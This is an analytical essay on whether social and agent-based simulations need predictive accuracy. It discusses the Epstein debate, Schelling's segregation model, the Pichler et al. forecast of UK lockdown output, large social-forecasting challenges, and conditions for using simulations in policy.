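Other items on Epstein's list, such as setting plausible limits on outcomes and offering options during a crisis, do need some predictive accuracy. If a simulation's ranges are supposed to contain the outcome 90% of the time but do so only half the time, they will mislead the people who rely on them.

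### Earthquakes that nobody can forecast

Epstein's main argument is that accepted sciences explain things they cannot predict. Plate tectonics explains earthquakes, but geologists cannot say when and where the next one will strike. Evolution explains how new species arise, but biologists cannot predict next year's flu strain. Epstein considers the Artificial Anasazi model explanatory in the same way, without insisting that it predicts.

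Thompson and Derr (2009), in *Contra Epstein, Good Explanations Predict*, replied that these examples support the opposite conclusion. Plate tectonics explains and predicts roughly where earthquakes happen. It cannot predict that an earthquake of a certain strength will hit a certain town on a certain day, and they argue that it cannot explain such an earthquake either. They cite the philosopher Carl Hempel's symmetry thesis, which holds that whatever explains an event afterwards could have predicted it beforehand.

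The symmetry between explanation and prediction is too strict for single events. After an earthquake, seismologists can work out which fault slipped and how far, and so learn about underground conditions they could not have measured in advance. Troitzsch notes that even Hempel accepted that we sometimes learn the conditions for an event were present only because it happened. Troitzsch concludes that the symmetry thesis holds in logic but not in practice.

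But Thompson and Derr are right that plate tectonics gained acceptance partly through its predictions. In 1965, the geophysicist J. Tuzo Wilson predicted which way the sea floor would slip along certain faults between mid-ocean ridges. Two years later, Lynn Sykes confirmed this from earthquake records. Epstein's own examples of theories that guide data collection are similar. Physicists deduced from James Clerk Maxwell's equations that radio waves should exist, then looked for and found them. The Artificial Anasazi model has no comparable success, so the comparison with plate tectonics makes it look better supported than it is.

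Troitzsch argues that the two sides mean different things by "predict", and separates forecasts of an exact value from forecasts of an expected value with a margin of error. Suppose a theory implies that a region has a major earthquake once every 50 years on average, at random times. The chance of at least one in the next ten years is

1 − e^(−10/50) = 18 percent.

A theory can face a demanding test without forecasting any single event. For example, a theory of earthquakes may be unable to predict the year of a major earthquake but still give each of 100 separate regions an 18% chance of having one within ten years. About 18 of the regions should then have one, and a count of 40 would be strong evidence against the theory.

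Troitzsch's distinction resolves much of the disagreement but leaves open how much evidence a simulation needs. Showing what kinds of behaviour are possible tests a simulation only if it also rules out some behaviour and somebody checks whether the excluded behaviour occurs.

### Tolerant people in segregated neighbourhoods

Thompson and Derr illustrate their view with Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Households of two colours live on a grid, and a household moves if too few of its eight neighbours share its colour. Suppose each household wants at least three similar neighbours, so it would accept being in the minority. If the two colours are equally common and mixed at random, the chance of having two or fewer similar neighbours is

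(1 + 8 + 28) / 256 = 14 percent.

When these households move, they leave neighbours of their own colour with fewer similar neighbours, and some of those neighbours move too. The grid gradually becomes segregated, although every household would accept a mixed neighbourhood. If households instead insist on at least seven similar neighbours, about 96 percent are dissatisfied at first. They keep moving to random vacancies, and the grid stays mixed.

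Thompson and Derr infer that integrated neighbourhoods should be full of intolerant people trying to leave, and segregated ones full of tolerant people. They suspect that research would confirm this but cite none. A survey could test this bold prediction, but the prediction depends on households moving at random. If intolerant households can choose where to go, they will look for neighbourhoods of their own colour, and segregated neighbourhoods will contain many of them. A failed prediction would then count against the assumption of random moves, but the claim that mild preferences can segregate a town might still be true.

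### A challenge and a cancelled contest

The dispute would matter less if social simulations had a record of successful predictions. In *Predicting Social Systems*, Edmonds, Polhill and Hales (2019) asked for documented examples of models that had predicted useful aspects of complex social systems. They noted that anyone who asks a modeller to compare untried policies is implicitly asking for predictions.

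In a forum post also titled *Predicting Social Systems*, Edmonds reported that only one person had offered a possible example, which turned out to explain known data. Edmonds had also begun searching the literature but had not found a convincing case. Many teams were modelling Covid-19 by then, but Edmonds observed that they kept adapting their models to the latest figures, which made the work more like explanation than prediction.

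Some modellers with good examples may never have seen the open call, which was not a systematic survey. It was also limited to complex social systems, so successful predictions of laboratory games might not have qualified. Still, a single unsuitable example is a poor result, because supporters of social simulation had a strong motive to reply.

An earlier attempt to collect forecasts had also failed. The European Social Simulation Association announced a contest to predict Sweden's general election on 9 September 2018 (ESSA 2018). Every model had to be agent-based and use public data. Modellers were to state, by 31 July, the probability of each possible government and whether it would have a majority. People at a conference in August would then each distribute 20 tokens among the models they trusted. The contest could have shown whether the models that experts found most convincing also predicted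 best, but the organizers had to cancel it.

Its scoring rule would have encouraged modellers to overstate their confidence in any case. The prize for prediction was to go to the model that gave the highest probability to the actual outcome, so a modeller who thought one government had a 60 percent chance could have improved their odds of winning by claiming 100 percent. The Brier score would have discouraged this by penalizing false certainty.

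*The practice and rhetoric of prediction* (Edmonds, 2023) recommends that modellers avoid implying that their models can predict until others have repeatedly and independently verified that they can. The paper makes an exception for modellers predicting what their own simulation will do, since this tests whether they understand it.

### The fall in British output in spring 2020

A documented success appeared within a year of the challenge. Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues (2020), in *Production networks and epidemic spreading*, simulated how the first Covid-19 lockdown would affect the British economy. In results released on 21 May 2020, they forecast that output in the second quarter would be 21.5 percent lower than in the last quarter of 2019.

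The simulation has 55 industries, each represented by one firm, and a single household that stands for all consumers. Every simulated day, firms hire or dismiss workers, order supplies and produce as much as they can to meet demand. They follow rules of thumb and do not search for the best plan. The lockdown keeps some people from working and changes what consumers buy, and the effects spread as firms run short of customers or supplies.

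How far the effects spread depends on which supplies a firm can do without. A steelworks needs iron and energy, but it also buys from restaurants, perhaps for its canteen. Suppose demand for steel is at 90 percent of its normal level, the workforce at 80, iron supplies at 70, energy at 100 and restaurants at 10. If steel requires every input in fixed proportions and the works has no stocks, production falls to 10 percent because the canteen is closed. Pichler and colleagues count only critical inputs, which gives

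production = smallest of (90, 80, 70, 100) = 70 percent.

Industry analysts identified the critical inputs by rating whether each industry could keep producing for two months without each of its inputs. Their ratings gave the rules some support from outside the model.

The official estimate put the fall at 22.1 percent. Whyte (2020), in *August 2020 GDP Tracker*, gives a smaller official figure of 20.4 percent because it measures the fall from the first quarter of 2020, when output had already dropped slightly. Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues (2021), in *In and out of lockdown*, compare their forecast with others made in May:

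| Forecast | Predicted fall | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Pichler and colleagues | 21.5% | 0.6 points |
| Median of institutions and financial firms | 16.6% | 5.5 points |
| Bank of England | 30% | 7.9 points |

The forecast was a prospective prediction, because nobody had an official figure for the quarter when it appeared. But the quarter was more than half over and the lockdown had lasted two months, so the forecast mainly tested whether the model could estimate the output lost to known restrictions. It did not test whether anyone could have foreseen the pandemic or the government's response.

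The accuracy may have been partly luck. If an unsound model's forecast were equally likely to fall anywhere between 10 and 35 percent, it would have about a 5 percent chance of coming within 0.6 points of the actual figure. The more such forecasts there were, the less surprising it is that one came this close.

### What the later analysis credited

In 2021, Pichler and colleagues examined how much of their forecast's success was due to luck. They varied the shocks, the production rules and other settings, and found that the original model predicted total output about as well as any version they developed with hindsight. This makes it less likely that the forecast's accuracy depended on one lucky setting.

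They credited a balance between the severity of the shocks and the rigidity of production. The simulated economy almost completely collapsed with severe shocks and fixed recipes for every product, while the recession was much too small with mild shocks and easy substitution. Realistic stocks of supplies also improved the results. Pichler says in Complexity Science Hub's *Predicting the economic downturn during the pandemic* that including supply-chain disruption was key to making good forecasts.

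The figure for total output cannot show which combination of shocks and production rules was correct, because several gave good results. In May 2020, the researchers treated inputs that analysts had rated as partly critical as non-critical, because this matched the available data somewhat better. In 2021, with hindsight, they treated these inputs as half-critical for the same reason.

Results for separate industries are a stronger test of the mechanism, and they were less accurate. The original forecast missed by about 14 points in a typical industry, and the researchers' preferred later version by about 12. The later version did well for most industries but failed for some, including vehicle manufacturing and air transport. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel when the industries are added together. If 55 equally large industries had independent errors of 14 points, the typical error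 in the total would be about 14/√55 = 1.9 points. An error of 0.6 in the total is therefore weak evidence that the model was accurate for each industry.

Simulating an event after it has happened does not guarantee a good match. *Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* (2026) simulated the pandemic in Austria retrospectively. Simulated output fell by 4.6 percent in the first year, about 70 percent of the actual 6.6 percent fall. In the second year, it grew by 13.5 percent, compared with 4.6 percent in reality. The paper calls the model a faithful way to trace the effects of shocks, which is too generous given its error in the recovery.

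### How poorly people predict societies

Two large studies suggest that accurate social prediction is difficult by any method. In the Fragile Families Challenge, which reported its results in 2020, organizers gave researchers nearly 13,000 variables on 4,242 American families, collected from a child's birth to age nine. They also released some outcomes at age 15 and asked teams to predict the rest, including school grades, eviction and material hardship.

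The organizers received valid entries from 160 teams. The teams could not see the outcomes they had to predict, which made this a good test. Compared with predicting the average for everyone, the best predictions reduced the squared error by only about 20 percent for grades and material hardship, and by about 5 percent for the other four outcomes. These reductions lower the typical error by only about 11 and 2.5 percent. A simple statistical model with four variables did almost as well as the best entries.

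The Forecasting Collaborative, which published its findings in 2023, asked social scientists to make monthly forecasts, covering a year, of measures of American society such as life satisfaction, political polarization and prejudice. The first round began in May 2020 with 86 teams, and the second began six months later with 120. On average, the teams' forecasts were no more accurate than those made by a sample of the public or by simple rules such as "no change". Teams did better if they had expertise in the topic, used simpler models and based their forecasts on earlier data.

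Neither study mainly tested social simulations, so they do not show that simulations must fail. The Fragile Families Challenge also concerned individual families, whose lives can be unpredictable even when a population's average is not. Nobody can predict a single toss of a fair coin, but the share of heads in 10,000 tosses will be between 49 and 51 percent about 95 percent of the time. The Forecasting Collaborative is more relevant to simulations of whole societies because it shows that averages can be hard to predict too. Unlike coin tosses, people influence one another and respond to the same events.

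### Societies that change their own rules

A system with complicated interactions can still be predictable. In a row of black and white cells, for example, each cell's next colour might depend on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. A rule assigns a next colour to each of the eight patterns that three cells can form. Some rules produce very complicated behaviour, but a researcher who has seen what follows each pattern knows the rule and can predict the row's future by applying it repeatedly.

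Now suppose a grey cell appears. There are 27 possible patterns of three colours, and the old record covers only eight of them. If a rule can assign any of the three colours to each of the other 19, more than a billion rules (3¹⁹) fit the old record perfectly but differ in their predictions for patterns that include grey. Collecting more records from before the grey cell appeared would not show which of these rules is right.

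Societies produce novelties themselves when people invent technologies, found political parties or create institutions. A simulation can include agents that learn and change their behaviour, but its builder still has to specify what they could invent. This limits long forecasts more than short ones. The 2020 lockdown was new to Britain, for example, but steelworks still needed iron over the next few months. Even when a forecast fails, a growing gap between the simulation and events can be a sign that the old rules no longer apply.

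People may also change an outcome because they have seen a forecast of it. Suppose 1,000 drivers would visit a beach if nobody published a forecast, and every two cars in the forecast put off one driver. Then

visitors = 1,000 − 0.5 × forecast.

A public forecast can be accurate if the forecaster knows how people will react to it. For example, if a forecast of 1,000 cars would bring only 500 but a forecast of 667 would bring 667, the forecaster can publish 667 and be right. Forecasters rarely know how people will react, and some hope to be wrong. An epidemiologist who forecasts thousands of deaths may want the public to prevent them. Such a forecast needs to state what would happen if people ignored it and how they would have to respond to avoid that outcome.

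### Policies that nobody tries

Governments often want a simulation to compare policies, and most of the policies in such a comparison never happen. Pichler and colleagues designed their 2020 model for this purpose. They estimated British output one month after several possible decisions, as a share of its level before the lockdown:

| Decision | Output after a month |
|---|---|
| Continue the lockdown | 74% |
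| Reopen manufacturing, construction and related industries | 76% |
| Reopen all industries that do not serve consumers directly | 82% |
| Reopen all industries | 84% |

They favoured reopening most industries that did not deal directly with consumers, because this brought most of the economic benefit with a relatively small increase in infections. The accurate forecast for the second quarter supports the model's account of the lockdown, but it gives much less support to the eight-point difference between the first and third rows, because Britain could not follow both courses at once.

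Two models can match all the observed data and still predict different effects from a policy. Suppose factories produce 75 percent of their normal output during a lockdown. Two models reproduce this figure exactly, but the cause is missing workers in the first and missing supplies in the second. If the government lets factory workers return but keeps the suppliers closed, output rises in the first model and stays at 75 percent in the second.

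Zhao and colleagues argue that when a policy is new, modellers need separate evidence for the model's mechanism. They compare a purely predictive model with a barometer, which helps to forecast the weather but does not cause it, so moving the needle by hand would not change the weather. They accept that checking predictions may be enough for situations that researchers have tested or can test. For new policies, they want modellers to define the outcome they are simulating, say which parts of the program correspond to which real causes, and give evidence for that correspondence.

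This is a reasonable demand, but a mechanism can be plausible and wrong. Copying successful neighbours seemed a natural rule until the Aragón experiment, and Macy and Sato's result depended on an unreported delay. A government that relied on such simulations because their rules seemed realistic could have made a serious mistake. Evidence for each rule would reduce this risk, but the rules can still interact in ways that no one has tested.

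Researchers can sometimes test a simulation's prediction of a policy's effect. If a government introduces a policy in randomly chosen towns, the other towns show approximately what would have happened without it. A simulation that predicts the difference between the two groups of towns in advance passes a test of its policy advice as well as its general accuracy. Governments cannot randomize a national lockdown, and a result from a few towns may not apply to a whole country.

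### Conditions on the use of simulations

Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, agree that ordinary accuracy tests cannot validate predictions about policies that never happen. They discuss simulations whose agents are language models, and warn that an untested simulation can mislead officials even if its builders mean well. An accurate one can also be dangerous, since a crowd simulation that could help planners design an evacuation could also help an attacker cause the most harm.

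They propose three conditions. Officials should not treat simulations of marginalized groups as neutral technical findings. The people a simulation represents should help design it, check it and interpret its results. Finally, an identifiable person must be accountable for each important decision, a party the sponsor does not control must validate the simulation, and affected people must have a way to challenge its use.

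In many fits to known data, the model's builder also judges the result, a weakness that independent validation would address. Participation can also reveal mistaken assumptions. Residents may know, for example, that people avoid a service because they fear the authorities. But Luo and colleagues go too far in treating any disagreement with a community's reports as a failure of the model. People who know their own experience may still not know how thousands of others would respond to a policy that nobody has tried.

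In *Using Agent-Based Modelling to Inform Policy*, Edmonds and ní Aodha (2019) suggest a more modest use for simulations, which is to find ways a policy could go wrong. They cite the collapse of the North Atlantic cod fishery as a case where scientific models made matters worse. If one run shows boats moving to a neighbouring fishery after a new quota, officials can watch for that, even if the simulation can't estimate how likely it is. This use requires less accuracy than choosing the best quota, although a simulation that produced hundreds of far-fetched dangers would be little help.

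### Combining explanation and prediction

Requiring every simulation to predict would also have a drawback, because the most accurate model is not always the best explanation. In *The Prediction-Explanation Fallacy* (2024), Del Giudice describes the mistake of treating a model built for prediction as an account of causes. A model that omits a real cause can predict better than one that includes it.

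Suppose that doubling the size of a group reduces giving by one token, but a small experiment can estimate this effect only to within about two tokens. A model that leaves out group size is wrong by one token for the larger group, a squared error of 1. A model that includes it has an average squared error of about 2² = 4 because the estimate is noisy, so the model that omits a real effect predicts better. If a larger experiment cuts the uncertainty to half a token, the second model's average squared error falls to about 0.25 and it predicts better. Judging models by their predictions could therefore favor the wrong explanation when there is little data.

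Hofman and colleagues argued in 2017 that accuracy and understandable causes complement each other. In 2021, Jake Hofman, Duncan Watts and ten co-authors developed this into a proposal for combining the two aims. They classified research by whether it studies particular causes or predicts outcomes, and by whether circumstances stay the same or change:

| | Circumstances stay the same | Circumstances change |
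|---|---|---|
| **Focus on particular factors** | Description | Explanation |
| **Focus on predicting outcomes** | Prediction | Integrative modelling |

Integrative modelling means predicting outcomes in circumstances that differ from those in the original data, for example after somebody intervenes. Under the proposal, researchers would state which kind of work they are doing and do more integrative modelling, but not every study would have to predict. A descriptive study can still be valuable, but researchers should not present it as a test of what a policy would do.

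With the British lockdown model, for example, the modellers could publish forecasts of total output and of each industry's output under every reopening option before the government chooses one. They could then score only the forecast for the chosen option. Doing the same in twenty countries that reopened in different ways would test most of the options. But governments do not choose at random. Countries with few infections might reopen sooner and also recover faster simply because they had few infections, so each forecast would have to account for the state of the epidemic.
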